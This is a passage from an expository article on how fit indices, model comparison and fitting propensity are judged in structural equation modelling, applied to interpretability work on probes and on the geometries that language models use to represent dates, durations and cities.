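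Hayduk, Cummings and colleagues (2007), in *Testing! testing! one, two, three*, also called Barrett's recommendations seriously flawed, but as supporters of strict testing. They saw scientific value in publishing models that fail, because a failed model can discredit a theory. McIntosh (2007), in *Rethinking fit assessment in structural equation modelling*, supported Barrett's call for a detailed diagnosis after a significant chi-square. McIntosh concluded that approximate indices added little to existing diagnostic methods, but left open whether to abandon the indices.

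The best argument for the strict side is that a model can fit closely and still be badly wrong. In the exercise survey, the reversed chain could have both arrows wrong and still fit perfectly. RMSEA measures how far a model's covariances are from the data, so a researcher who reads an RMSEA of 0.03 as "nearly the right theory" is assuming that a model with a close fit has only small errors in its theory. This argument also limits what a chi-square test can establish, since the reversed chain would pass that test too.

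Despite these disputes, nearly all published articles still report fit indices, and most researchers regard a model with small departures from perfect fit as tenable, according to Newsom's (2023) course notes on structural equation modeling.

### Better measurement and worse fit

Fit indices can also penalise good questionnaires. When the error in a theory stays the same, more reliable measurement tends to make the model's fit look worse. Hancock and Mueller called this the reliability paradox in 2011.

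Suppose two factors, anxiety and loneliness, correlate at 0.3, but a researcher fits a model in which they are uncorrelated. Three questions measure each factor. The model implies that all nine correlations between an anxiety question and a loneliness question are zero, but each is actually 0.3 times the product of the two questions' loadings. The table gives the fit indices that an unlimited sample would produce, first with good questions and then with poor ones.

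| Loading of every question | Correlations that the model sets to zero | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.095 | 0.159 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.94 |

The wrong model fails on RMSEA and SRMR with the good questions but passes on both with the poor ones, because noise hides the correlations that the model assumes are zero. Relying on these indices would therefore give a researcher who only wanted to publish a well-fitting model a reason to write worse questions.

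CFI moves the other way in this example. The good questions correlate strongly within each set, so the null model fits them very badly and the researcher's model looks excellent by comparison. Hu and Bentler's cutoffs therefore give conflicting results in both rows, although the theory contains the same mistake in each.

In *On Congruence and Incongruence of Measures of Fit in Structural Equation Modeling*, Moshagen and Auerswald (2018) reply that the paradox holds only for a particular definition and type of model error. In the table, the mistake about the factors is 0.3 throughout. If "the same error" instead means the same minimum of F, RMSEA can't change, because in an unlimited sample it depends only on that minimum and the degrees of freedom. The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help a psychologist who wants to know whether anxiety and loneliness are related. For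 that purpose the theory is equally wrong in both rows, yet RMSEA is nearly twice as large in the first.

### Tailored cutoffs and other remedies

One remedy is to derive new cutoffs for every study. In McNeish and Wolf's "dynamic" approach, the researcher repeats Hu and Bentler's kind of simulation with the study's own model, sample size and type of data. The researcher simulates one set of samples from the proposed model and another from a version with extra parameters, such as a correlation that the proposed model omits. The researcher then fits the proposed model to both sets and chooses a cutoff that separates them. In the anxiety example, the RMSEA cutoff would be higher for the good questions than for the poor ones.

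*Evaluating model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis* (Goretzko et al., 2023) used tailored cutoffs to re-examine 221 studies published in *Psychological Assessment* between 2015 and 2020. It found that readers should view the fit in many of these studies critically, especially where each question could load on only one factor. Many articles also omitted results needed to re-evaluate them, so the review cannot establish how often the original conclusions were wrong.

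In *Direct Discrepancy Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs for Arbitrary Covariance Structure Models*, McNeish and Wolf (2024) acknowledge that earlier versions of tailored cutoffs supported only certain models and response scales, and they propose an extension. Groskurth and colleagues add that no existing approach shows which index to trust when several give conflicting results.

Their own method addresses this with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a technique from signal detection. For every possible cutoff, it compares the share of wrong models the cutoff rejects with the share of correct models it rejects. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if an index separates wrong models from correct ones perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. The researcher keeps the indices with large areas and, for each, chooses the cutoff that best balances the risk of rejecting correct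 models against the risk of accepting wrong ones.

The answer still depends on which wrong model the researcher simulates. A cutoff that detects a missing correlation of 0.3 may miss an error nobody anticipated. If the simulated rival is an equivalent model, such as the fork in place of the chain, the two distributions coincide, so every index has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5 and no cutoff can separate the models.

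Equivalence testing (unrelated to equivalent models) reverses the burden of proof. In a chi-square test, the researcher assumes that a model fits until the data show otherwise, so a model is more likely to pass when the sample is small. In Marcoulides and Yuan's method, which *How Well Does Your Structural Equation Model Fit Your Data?* explains, the researcher assumes that the misfit is too large until the data show that it is tolerable. They calculate an upper 95 percent limit for RMSEA and accept the model only if that limit is below a benchmark.

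In the first worked example, RMSEA was 0.061 in both surveys. Its upper confidence limit is about 0.10 with 101 people and about 0.08 with 301, so the larger survey supports the stronger claim about fit. This improves on the chi-square test, but researchers must still decide how much misfit to tolerate. Marcoulides and Yuan adjust the conventional benchmarks for sample size and degrees of freedom. This makes the benchmarks fairer across studies but does not justify the original values.

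A third remedy is to look at the individual residuals, the differences between observed and implied correlations. This would expose the error of 0.30 that SRMR hid by averaging. But a model of 11 questions has 55 residuals, and if a researcher tests each at the 5 percent level, two or three will look significant by chance. A large residual also doesn't show which way a missing arrow should point.

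### Baselines for probes and patches

Researchers who study networks have no equivalent of Hu and Bentler's cutoffs, but they rely on similar global scores: a probe's accuracy, the variance a shape explains, stress, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Among fit indices, CFI is the closest analogy, because each of these scores means little without a baseline.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this for probes. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Such a probe might succeed because the activations encode parts of speech, or because it has memorised which words are nouns. To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They called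 this a control task, and defined "selectivity" as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a flexible probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 92 percent on the random labels, while a simpler one scores 96 and 71. The flexible probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the simpler probe. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found a similar reversal in ELMo, where probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but substantially less selective.

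Later work questioned whether selectivity was the right correction. Pimentel and colleagues (*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, 2020) argued that to measure how much information the activations contain, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one underestimates it. Voita and Titov (*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, 2020) measured how compactly a probe could encode the labels, which penalised probes that needed many examples. Their measure separated real labels from random ones and varied less with the probe's settings than accuracy did. Neither method tests whether the network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2021) removed properties from a model's activations and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing it would change the model's behaviour.

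The share of variance that a shape explains also needs a baseline. Seven weekday centroids span at most six dimensions, so the best plane through them captures at least a third of their variance, however they are arranged. The share also depends on which total the researcher uses. If a circle explains 95 percent of the variance among the centroids, but differences between weekdays make up only a tenth of the variance among individual activations, the circle explains 9.5 percent of the variance among individual activations.

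Averaging more sentences into each centroid can produce a conflict like the one between RMSEA and CFI. The averaging reduces noise, so the circle explains a larger share of the variance, but a test of whether the centroids lie exactly on a circle also becomes more likely to reject that hypothesis.

Stress measures the mismatch between distances in a projection of the activations and the distances that a candidate geometry requires. In 1964 the statistician Joseph Kruskal suggested that a stress of 0.05 was good and 0.2 poor, for a related method of drawing maps from distances. But low stress is easier to reach with few points or many dimensions, so the same value can be weaker evidence of a good fit for the seven days of the week than for 100 dates.

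In IIA, a patch can count as a success without having any effect. If a researcher pairs weekday prompts at random, the donor names the same day as the original in about one pair in seven. The predicted answer is then the original answer, so an ineffective patch still scores as correct. A more demanding baseline than this chance rate is a patch of the same size in a subspace chosen without using the hypothesis, such as the directions along which the activations vary most.

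Network researchers can often measure a baseline directly by training a control probe on the recorded activations. Psychologists who use surveys have to simulate people who obey a rival theory, so their cutoffs depend on how realistic the simulation is. For a circular probe, the controls can cover every possible order. Seven days fit around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring the starting point and the direction of travel, and a researcher can fit the probe to all of them. The centroids must first be reduced to fewer than six dimensions, because otherwise every order would fit perfectly. If the days' positions in the network were unrelated to the calendar, the calendar order would have about one chance in 360 of fitting best. If it did fit best, that would be good evidence that the network represents the order of the days, though not that the circle is continuous.

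## The bifactor model: the best fit without the best support

Psychologists who want to explain test scores usually fit several models and keep the one that fits best. Data can in principle separate models that are not equivalent, but the bifactor model wins these comparisons so regularly that critics doubt whether winning is much evidence for it. In *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019) counted 56 studies of psychiatric symptoms between 2010 and October 2017 that compared the bifactor model with its main rival. The bifactor model fit better in 95 percent of them.

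### Three structures for the same scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and people with one psychiatric disorder are more likely than average to have a second. Three kinds of factor model explain such correlations differently:

- In a correlated factors model, each test measures one ability, such as verbal or spatial ability. The abilities correlate, and the model leaves those correlations unexplained.
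- In a higher-order model, a general factor explains the correlations between abilities. It affects a vocabulary test only by way of verbal ability.
- In a bifactor model, every test depends directly on a general factor and also on one specific factor. None of the factors correlate with each other.

The choice between the models matters in psychiatry because the bifactor model's general factor, which researchers call p, would be a single predisposition to every kind of mental disorder. The correlated factors model has only narrower predispositions, such as those to distress, fear and "externalizing" (antisocial behaviour and substance use).

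The higher-order model is nested in the bifactor model. Suppose verbal ability loads 0.8 on the general factor. A vocabulary test that loads 0.9 on verbal ability then loads indirectly 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the general factor and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on the part of verbal ability that the general factor doesn't explain. For a comprehension test that loads 0.7 on verbal ability, these loadings are 0.56 and 0.42. The ratio is 4 to 3 for both tests because both depend on the same link between verbal and general ability. The bifactor model lets each test have its own ratio. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* (2016) calls the fixed ratio the "proportionality constraint" and discusses Gignac's finding that the higher-order model fits worse the more the data violate this constraint.

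Whether the correlated factors model is nested in the bifactor model depends on the number of factors. With three factors, a higher-order model has three loadings to reproduce three correlations, so it is usually equivalent to the correlated factors model. Both are then nested in the bifactor model. Four factors have six correlations, which may follow a pattern that no single general factor could produce. In that case, neither the correlated factors model nor the bifactor model is a special case of the other.

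Unless the fitting software fails, a model fits at least as well as any model nested in it. The bifactor model usually fits noticeably better because real tests overlap in untidy ways. Panic disorder, for example, has features of both distress and fear, and the bifactor model's extra loadings can absorb some of that overlap.

### Setting fit against complexity

Researchers often begin with the chi-square difference test, which applies to nested models. They subtract the general model's chi-square from the restricted model's and compare the result with what chance would produce if the restricted model were right. Greene and colleagues simulated 11 symptom counts that depended on three factors. The bifactor model for these counts has eight more parameters than the correlated factors model, because it adds 11 loadings and drops three correlations. If the correlated factors model were exactly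 right, the difference would exceed 15.5 in 5 percent of samples. Like the ordinary chi-square test, this test tends to reject the restricted model for smaller errors as the sample grows.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also work for models that are not nested. If L is the highest likelihood a model can reach, k its number of parameters and N the number of people, then

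- AIC = −2 ln L + 2k
- BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

and lower values are better. When Greene and colleagues fitted both models to covariances that a correlated factors model implied exactly, the two fitted equally well. AIC therefore favoured the correlated factors model by 2 × 8 = 16 points. With 1,000 people, BIC favoured it by 8 × ln 1,000 = 55.26.

In another simulation, one symptom count also loaded 0.3 on a second factor, and neither fitted model allowed for this. The comparison below is derived from the averages that Greene and colleagues report.

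| | 10,000 people | 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in −2 ln L with the bifactor model | 53 | 92 |
| AIC penalty for eight extra parameters | 16 | 16 |
| BIC penalty for eight extra parameters | 74 | 79 |
| Model with the lower AIC | Bifactor | Bifactor |
| Model with the lower BIC | Correlated factors | Bifactor |

The improvement in fit grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, but the BIC penalty grows only with its logarithm. With 10,000 people, a researcher who relied on BIC would choose the structure that generated the data, but with 20,000 they would reject it.

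A difference in AIC or BIC could also be due to chance. Vuong's 1989 test, which Merkle, You and Preacher applied to structural equation models in 2016, checks for this by comparing the log-likelihood of each person's scores under the two models. If each person's log-likelihood is the same under both, as it always is for equivalent models, the data cannot distinguish them. Otherwise, the researcher divides the average difference by its standard error. Suppose the difference averages 0.02 across 400 people, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total is 8, so two models with the same number of parameters differ by 16 points on AIC. Although that looks decisive, the standard error is 0.5/√400 = 0.025, so the ratio is only 0.8, well below the 1.96 needed for significance.

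In the simulations, the test never identified the correlated factors model as the closer one when it used AIC's penalty. With BIC's penalty, it worked when the unmodelled loading or correlation was 0.1 but became less reliable from 0.3 upwards.

A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidence, also called marginal likelihood. A model's evidence is the probability it assigns to the data, averaged over its parameters' prior, the distribution of values considered plausible before seeing the data. Suppose one model predicts a correlation of exactly 0.30, while another treats every value from −1 to 1 as equally likely. If the correlation in a survey is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, the Bayes factor is about 16 in favour of the precise model, because the flexible one spread its probability over values that did not occur. If the correlation is 0.45 with the same standard error, the factor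 is between 5 and 6 in favour of the flexible model.

BIC approximates this calculation. A difference of 55.26 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about a trillion to one. But BIC accounts for a model's flexibility only by counting its parameters, whereas a full Bayes factor also reflects which patterns those parameters let the model fit. A full Bayes factor therefore depends on the prior. For example, if the flexible model allowed only correlations from 0 to 1, the factor of 16 would fall to 8.

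Cross-validation tests a model's predictions directly by estimating its parameters from one half of the sample, fixing them, and measuring the misfit in the other half. McFarland, in *Modeling General and Specific Abilities*, found that cross-validation identified the model behind simulated scores better than several fit indices did. On real scores from the Woodcock–Johnson III, a battery of ability tests, the bifactor model still performed best. Preacher and Merkle (2012) describe an older comparison by Cudeck and Browne, in which AIC and BIC performed about as well as cross-validation.

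Cross-validation penalises a model that has fitted the noise in one sample. It would not remove the bifactor model's advantage in the table, because the extra loading exists in the whole population and would recur in every new sample.

### Winning on another model's data

Murray and Johnson raised this concern in 2013 using three simulated data sets of 500 people, all generated by a higher-order model. According to *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models* (Morgan, Hodge and colleagues, 2015), the higher-order and bifactor models had identical fit indices in the data set without complications. The bifactor model fitted better in the other two, where Murray and Johnson had added loadings of 0.2 on a second factor and small correlations between residuals.

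Because chance could have affected a result from one sample per condition, Morgan and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per condition, this time without complications, and found a less one-sided pattern. When a correlated factors model had generated data for 800 people, CFI and RMSEA ranked that model best or joint best in at least 99 percent of samples. BIC could also err in the opposite direction, selecting the higher-order model in 91 percent of the samples that a bifactor model had generated with 800 people and three tests per factor.

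Greene and colleagues added the complications one at a time to data simulated from a correlated factors model. They drew 500 samples at each of nine sizes, from 500 to 40,000 people. When a symptom count loaded on a second factor, the average RMSEA, CFI and SRMR were never better for the correlated factors model than for the bifactor model at any sample size. When the complication was a correlation between two symptoms of the same factor, RMSEA was usually better for the correlated factors model. The bifactor model's advantage in fit therefore depends on which complication the correlated factors model omits.

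Bader and Moshagen (2022), in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias*, replied that the indices had worked correctly. If the simulated data contained a loading that both models omitted, both models were wrong, but the bifactor model was closer to the data. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022), in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*, accepted this but argued that the bias lies in how researchers interpret the result. A psychologist who sees the better fit tends to conclude that a general factor, p, exists, although none generated the simulated data.

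The defenders' criterion may be enough for predicting symptoms, but to say that p exists is to make a claim about causes. Fit is especially weak evidence for that claim here, since a higher-order general factor can produce the same correlations as three correlated factors. Greene and colleagues cite a more relevant check by Watts and colleagues, who refitted the bifactor model after removing each of 15 indicators in turn. A truly general factor should hardly change, but the factors from the different runs agreed poorly. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues consider whether a network of direct links between abilities underlies the data instead.

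### Fitting random data

Preacher (2006), in *Quantifying Parsimony in Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed measuring a model's flexibility by fitting it to data unrelated to the theory. The measure, called fitting propensity, is the model's average ability to fit diverse data patterns. To estimate it, Preacher generated 10,000 random correlation matrices for six variables, with every possible matrix of positive correlations equally likely.

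Two models gave very different results even though each had 11 free parameters. One was a simplex, which suits repeated measurements whose correlations fade as they get further apart in time. The other had a single factor behind all six variables. With a cutoff of 0.08 for the typical error in the correlations, the simplex fitted 27 of the 10,000 matrices and the factor model fitted 136, with only four in common.

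Extra parameters don't always make a model more flexible, either. In another of Preacher's comparisons, a model with 12 parameters fitted random data worse than one with nine. The larger model kept two factors uncorrelated, which forced nine correlations to be zero.

Preacher then ranked five published models of well-being by how well they fit random data. The ranking matched their ranking on the real data, except that two models with nearly the same fitting propensity swapped places. A researcher could therefore have predicted most of the ranking from the models' flexibility alone. Fitting propensity can't help choose between equivalent models, because they fit exactly the same data sets.

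*On the complexity of item response theory models* (Bonifay and Cai, 2017) applied the method to models of individual test answers, using 1,000 random data sets. The bifactor model and an exploratory factor model, which lets every question load on every factor, tended to fit any possible data. A one-factor model fitted few of the data sets, even though it had one more parameter than the others (21 versus 20, according to *Rethinking Complexity in item response theory models*, 2016).

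Bonifay, Cai and colleagues showed in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025) that bifactor models also differ from one another in fitting propensity. They fitted three versions, each with 48 parameters, to 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables. Hardly any model fits random data well by normal standards, so they counted how often the discrepancy F fell below a lenient threshold of 4.

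| Specific factors | Correlations the specific factors can adjust | Matrices with F below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 35 of 120 | 41.7% |
| Four | 24 of 120 | 35.0% |
| Five | 18 of 120 | 29.6% |

The differences in the third column result from those in the second. A specific factor shared by six variables can adjust all 15 correlations among them, while one shared by three variables can adjust only three. Fewer, larger specific factors therefore make the model more flexible with the same number of parameters.

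Models with equal propensity can still fit different data. Bonifay and colleagues compared a correlated factors model with a variant of the bifactor model, both with 42 parameters, and found that they reached the threshold about equally often. But each reached it for 7 to 10 percent of the matrices where the other failed. Real data that only one of the two models fits would be good evidence for that model.

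In *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models* (2025, first published online in 2022), Bader and Moshagen fitted common factor models to three million random covariance matrices and attributed most of the differences in fitting propensity to the number of parameters. If that were generally true, indices such as RMSEA, which adjust for this number, would allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that the study did not compare models with equal numbers of parameters. The study also dropped every matrix for which any model failed to converge, which removed up to 78 percent of the matrices in one condition.

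They also object that Bader and Moshagen used only positive correlations. This objection is weaker, because scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and Preacher had imposed the same restriction. A model's tendency to fit impossible data may not matter much in practice. Preacher had warned that judgements about fitting propensity could depend heavily on which data a researcher treats as possible.

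### Predictions that could fail

In 2002 Meehl and Waller proposed testing a model on correlations that had played no part in estimating it. MacCallum, Browne and Preacher, in *Comments on the Meehl–Waller (2002) Procedure for Appraisal of Path Analysis Models*, explain the steps:

1. Estimate the coefficients from just enough of the correlations.
2. Predict the remaining correlations and measure the error.
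3. Create rival models by deleting one arrow and adding another, and test each rival in the same way.
4. See where the original model's error ranks among those of its rivals.

In the exercise survey, the correlation is 0.6 between exercise and sleep and 0.5 between sleep and marks, so the chain predicts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 between exercise and marks. If the survey finds 0.40, the prediction is off by 0.10, and the chain has no parameter left to adjust to reduce that error.

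MacCallum and colleagues approved of the principle but objected that the error depends on which correlation the researcher holds back. If the researcher estimates the chain from the 0.6 and the 0.40 instead, sleep and marks should correlate at 0.40/0.6 = 0.67. They correlate at 0.5, so the error is now 0.17. In Meehl and Waller's own example, the preferred model had an error of 0.10 and a rival had 0.32. When MacCallum and colleagues held back a different correlation, the preferred model's error rose to 0.34. Both versions of the test checked only one of the preferred model's four coefficients.

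Another problem was that equivalent models could rank differently. MacCallum and colleagues constructed two with the same error, 0.44, but percentile ranks of 0.33 and 0.50, because changing each model's arrows produced a different set of rivals. Using the same rivals for both models would remove this difference, and holding back each correlation in turn would show how much the results depend on which one is held back. Neither change would make the procedure test coefficients that the held-back correlations don't involve.

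### What a shape could have fitted

The case for measuring flexibility also applies to shapes in activation space. Suppose a researcher records one number for each day of the week, such as the position of its centroid along some direction, and fits the wave a + b cos(2πv/T) + c sin(2πv/T), where v is the day's number and T is the period in days. If the seven numbers are random, a wave with one cycle per week explains a third of their variance on average. If the researcher can also try waves with two or three cycles per week, the best of the three explains 61 percent on average. All three waves have the same number of coefficients, so counting coefficients would not capture the advantage of choosing among them.

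The test of all 360 weekday orders can measure this advantage if the researcher refits every candidate to each order with the same freedom to choose periods and projections. Botha, Shapiro and Steiger proposed a similar method for factor models in 1988. They scored a model by the share of random data sets that it fitted no better than the real data.

As in the dispute over positive correlations, the result depends on which random data the researcher uses. Shuffling the numbers 1 to 100 destroys the similarity between neighbours such as 41 and 42. If the real activations change gradually from one number to the next, almost any smooth curve will fit them better than it fits the shuffled ones. To test whether the numbers form a helix rather than some other smooth curve, the researcher needs random paths on which neighbours stay close together. If a flexible helix fits most of these paths, its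 fit to the real activations is weak evidence for a helix. A circle with a period of ten is easier to refute, because 3, 13 and 23 would have to share a point.

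## Dates and durations: several shapes with nearly the same score

Interpretability researchers have mostly looked for one shape at a time. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead treat the choice of geometry as model selection. They fit seven candidate geometries to the same activations and rank them by score. They mainly study how language models represent times, such as dates, durations and hours of the day. They identify a best-fitting geometry for nearly every kind of question, but the scores are often very close, partly because of how the method works.

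### From required distances to a score

Multidimensional scaling is an old technique for drawing a map from a table of distances. In supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS), the researcher calculates those distances from the labels. For dates, the label y runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate geometry and calculate the distance dᵢⱼ that it requires between prompts i and j.
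2. Use multidimensional scaling to give every prompt a target point in three dimensions, so that distances between targets approximate the required ones.
3. Fit a linear map W that sends each training activation as close as possible to its target.
4. Apply W to activations that played no part in the fitting, and measure the stress.

The third step is an ordinary linear probe whose targets come from the chosen geometry. With sums over all pairs of held-out prompts, the stress is

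S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. The square root of S is the typical error as a share of the required distances. A score of 2 means an error of about 37 percent, and a score of 6 means about 5 percent.

In the table, δ is the difference between two labels and λ is the difference between their logarithms, both taken as positive.

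| Geometry | Required distance | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | Equal steps in one direction |
| Logarithmic line | λ | Steps that shrink as the value grows |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | An arc with its ends far apart |
| Logarithmic semicircle | 2 sin(πλ/2) | The same arc with logarithmic spacing |
| Circle | 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) | A ring, measured straight across |
| Discrete circle | min(δ, M + 1 − δ), for whole-number labels up to M | A ring, measured in steps around the edge |
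| Clusters | 0 for the same value, 1 otherwise | Every value equally far from every other |

The circle and the discrete circle both require a ring of points at the observed values, and neither constrains the space between those points. So despite their names, they don't correspond to the two possible answers to whether the weekdays form a dial or seven separate states.

Some of these rules are also impossible to satisfy. On the discrete circle, spring and autumn are two steps apart and summer is one step from each, so summer must lie exactly halfway between them. Winter must lie there too, yet summer and winter should be two steps apart. Even perfect activations would therefore score only about 2.9 for four equally common seasons. Clusters have a similar problem, because at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions, so they had no real chance of scoring best with 365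 dates.

The best-scoring shape is only the best of those tested. UKP Lab has since added other shapes, including a torus, a spiral and a sphere, to *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, its software for the method.

### Tasks, winners and gaps

Each prompt describes three people doing the same thing at different times and then asks about one of them. For example, three people take a bus on different dates, and the model has to complete "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the correct person's date. Tiblias and colleagues used eight kinds of question and eight models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They recorded activations at several token positions in every layer, and their main results come from the last token of the prompt.

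The table gives the two best scores for the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B.

| What the prompt asks | Best shape | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Whose date comes first | Circle, 2.27 | Discrete circle, 2.21 |
| Whose date falls in a given season | Clusters, 6.85 | Semicircle, 6.55 |
| Whose date falls in a warm or cold month | Six shapes tied at 6.31 | None |
| Whose activity ends first | Logarithmic line, 2.94 | Logarithmic semicircle, 2.35 |
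| Who is oldest, judging by historical events | Semicircle, 1.99 | Logarithmic semicircle, 1.92 |
| Who does something most often | Logarithmic line, 3.57 | Logarithmic semicircle, 2.02 |
| Who did something last, judging by clock times | Circle, 1.21 | Discrete circle, 1.14 |
| Who did something in a given part of the day | Clusters, 6.98 | Circle, 6.94 |

The same shapes scored best in most of the other models. The best-scoring shape depended on the question as well as the dates. The same three birthdays gave a circle when the question was who was oldest and clusters when it was about seasons.

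The gaps are harder to interpret. On the first question, the semicircle came third with 2.15. The circle's typical error in predicting the required distances was 32 percent, and the semicircle's was 34 percent. Kruskal's rule of thumb is based on the same square root, and he rated 20 percent as poor, although he did not have held-out predictions in mind. Neither shape describes the activations closely, and the choice between them depends on a difference of two percentage points.

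When there are few labels, nearly any shape fits. With two labels, warm and cold, there is only one distance to get right, so six shapes tied exactly. The circle scored zero because its formula puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues therefore recommend simpler probes for two-valued concepts. With four seasons, clusters fit best, with an error of about 3 percent. A straight line had an error of only about 4 percent, so a researcher who had tested only the line would have reported an almost perfect fit.

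Tiblias and colleagues caution that a network would appear to place durations on a logarithmic line even if it only put the expressions in order at even steps. Their durations run from one day to four years, in days, weeks, months and years, so the labels are themselves spaced roughly logarithmically. On a linear scale, the durations from one to ten days would take up less than 1 percent of the line. Durations of 100, 200, 300 days and so on would help to separate the two explanations.

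### What 500 bootstrap rounds settle

Tiblias and colleagues first ranked the shapes by cross-validation. They split the prompts into ten parts, fitted the map on nine, scored it on the tenth, and repeated the procedure five times. They then used a Friedman test to check whether the shapes' ranks differed more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test to check which pairs differed. For most questions, the top-ranked shape was not significantly better than the shapes in second to fourth place.

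To break these ties, they used bootstrapping. In each round they drew prompts at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, fitted the map to this sample and scored it on the prompts left out. They ran 500 rounds on every model except the 70B one, and one shape scored significantly better than the rest for every question except the one about warm and cold months.

But the 500 rounds reuse the same prompts, so they are not 500 new data sets. The circle's average score for dates has a standard error of 0.004, which implies that single rounds varied by about 0.004 × √500 = 0.09. With 50,000 rounds, the standard error would fall to 0.0004 without any new prompts. A researcher who counts rounds as separate observations can therefore make almost any gap significant by running more rounds. The spread between rounds is a better guide to uncertainty. For example, if the circle beat the semicircle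 in 495 of 500 rounds, its lead would not depend much on which of these prompts the researcher used.

A stable gap in error can still be unimportant. Bootstrapping could show that the circle's error is reliably two points lower, but not that the network treats dates as a cycle. The gap might come from an approximation in the targets or from noise that affects one shape more than another, and either would recur in every bootstrap resample.

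The winner also sometimes depended on the resampling method. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, the discrete circle won on dates in cross-validation, but the circle won by 1.86 to 1.84 in bootstrapping.

### Shuffled labels, added noise and cities

As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and fitted the winning shapes again. For the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B, the score fell from 1.93 to 1.00 for dates and from 5.51 to 1.00 for seasons. The projection therefore can't produce a good held-out score when activations and labels are unrelated.

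A random scatter of points would also score roughly 1 on the circle, because many distances would be about right by chance. The result for clock times therefore looks weak. The circle scored best, at 1.21, but it scored 0.99 with shuffled labels, and in Qwen the two scores were 1.04 and 0.98. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that they found no well-organised shape for clock times at the end of the prompt, although they found a clear circle at the end of the time expression.

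The control can show that the activations encode the season, but it does not test whether the projection imposed the shape. The cluster score collapsed, so the shuffle must have reassigned season labels prompt by prompt. Renaming whole seasons, so that every spring prompt became an autumn prompt, would not have changed the score, because clusters have no order. To test a shape, the researcher should keep each value's prompts together and shuffle the values, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word the same random label wherever it appeared. With only four seasons, a line in the order spring, autumn, winter, summer might then fit about as well as one in calendar order.

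*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the labels as a control for claims about decoding. Its control for claims about geometry is to scramble the coordinates of the activations separately for each of eight conditions, which keeps the conditions distinguishable but removes any alignment between them.

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the subspaces they found. They added random noise within the SMDS subspace in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, at the last token of the time expression. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same kind of noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Like an ablation, this is good evidence that the network needs information in the subspace, but it doesn't favour the circle over the semicircle.

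Their other evidence that the models use these shapes is a correlation of 0.56 between a shape's score and the model's accuracy, across the three instruction-trained Llama models. Questions with four possible labels may explain much of this correlation, because almost any shape scores above 6 on them and the models also answered them relatively well. Among the five kinds of question with more than four labels, the scores and accuracies in the paper correlate at only about 0.2.

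The comparison of shapes is more convincing for cities. The prompts name where three people live and ask who lives closest to one of them. Tiblias and colleagues calculated the required distances from latitude and longitude on four surfaces.

| Model | Sphere | Distance along the Earth's surface | Cylinder | Flat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.29 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.14 | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.77 |
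| Gemma 2 2B | 2.25 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.95 |

The sphere scored at least 0.30 higher than the flat map in all three models, and many different cities constrain the projection more than four seasons do. The gap between the first two columns is less informative. Both describe a globe, but one uses straight-line distances through it and the other uses distances along its surface, which no set of points in three dimensions can match exactly.

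### Why a free projection creates ties

Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the scores may be close because a network has "multiple equally valid representational geometries" and uses different ones for different tasks. That is possible, but a network with a single arrangement of centroids would also produce ties, because SMDS can fit a different projection for each shape.

An unrestricted circular probe has the same freedom, and a short derivation shows where it comes from. Let x₁, …, x₇ be the centroids of the seven weekdays, and suppose that they are affinely independent. This means that the six differences x₁ − x₇, …, x₆ − x₇ point in linearly independent directions. Now choose any seven target points t₁, …, t₇. Because the differences are independent, there is a matrix A with

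A(xᵢ − x₇) = tᵢ − t₇ for i = 1, …, 6.

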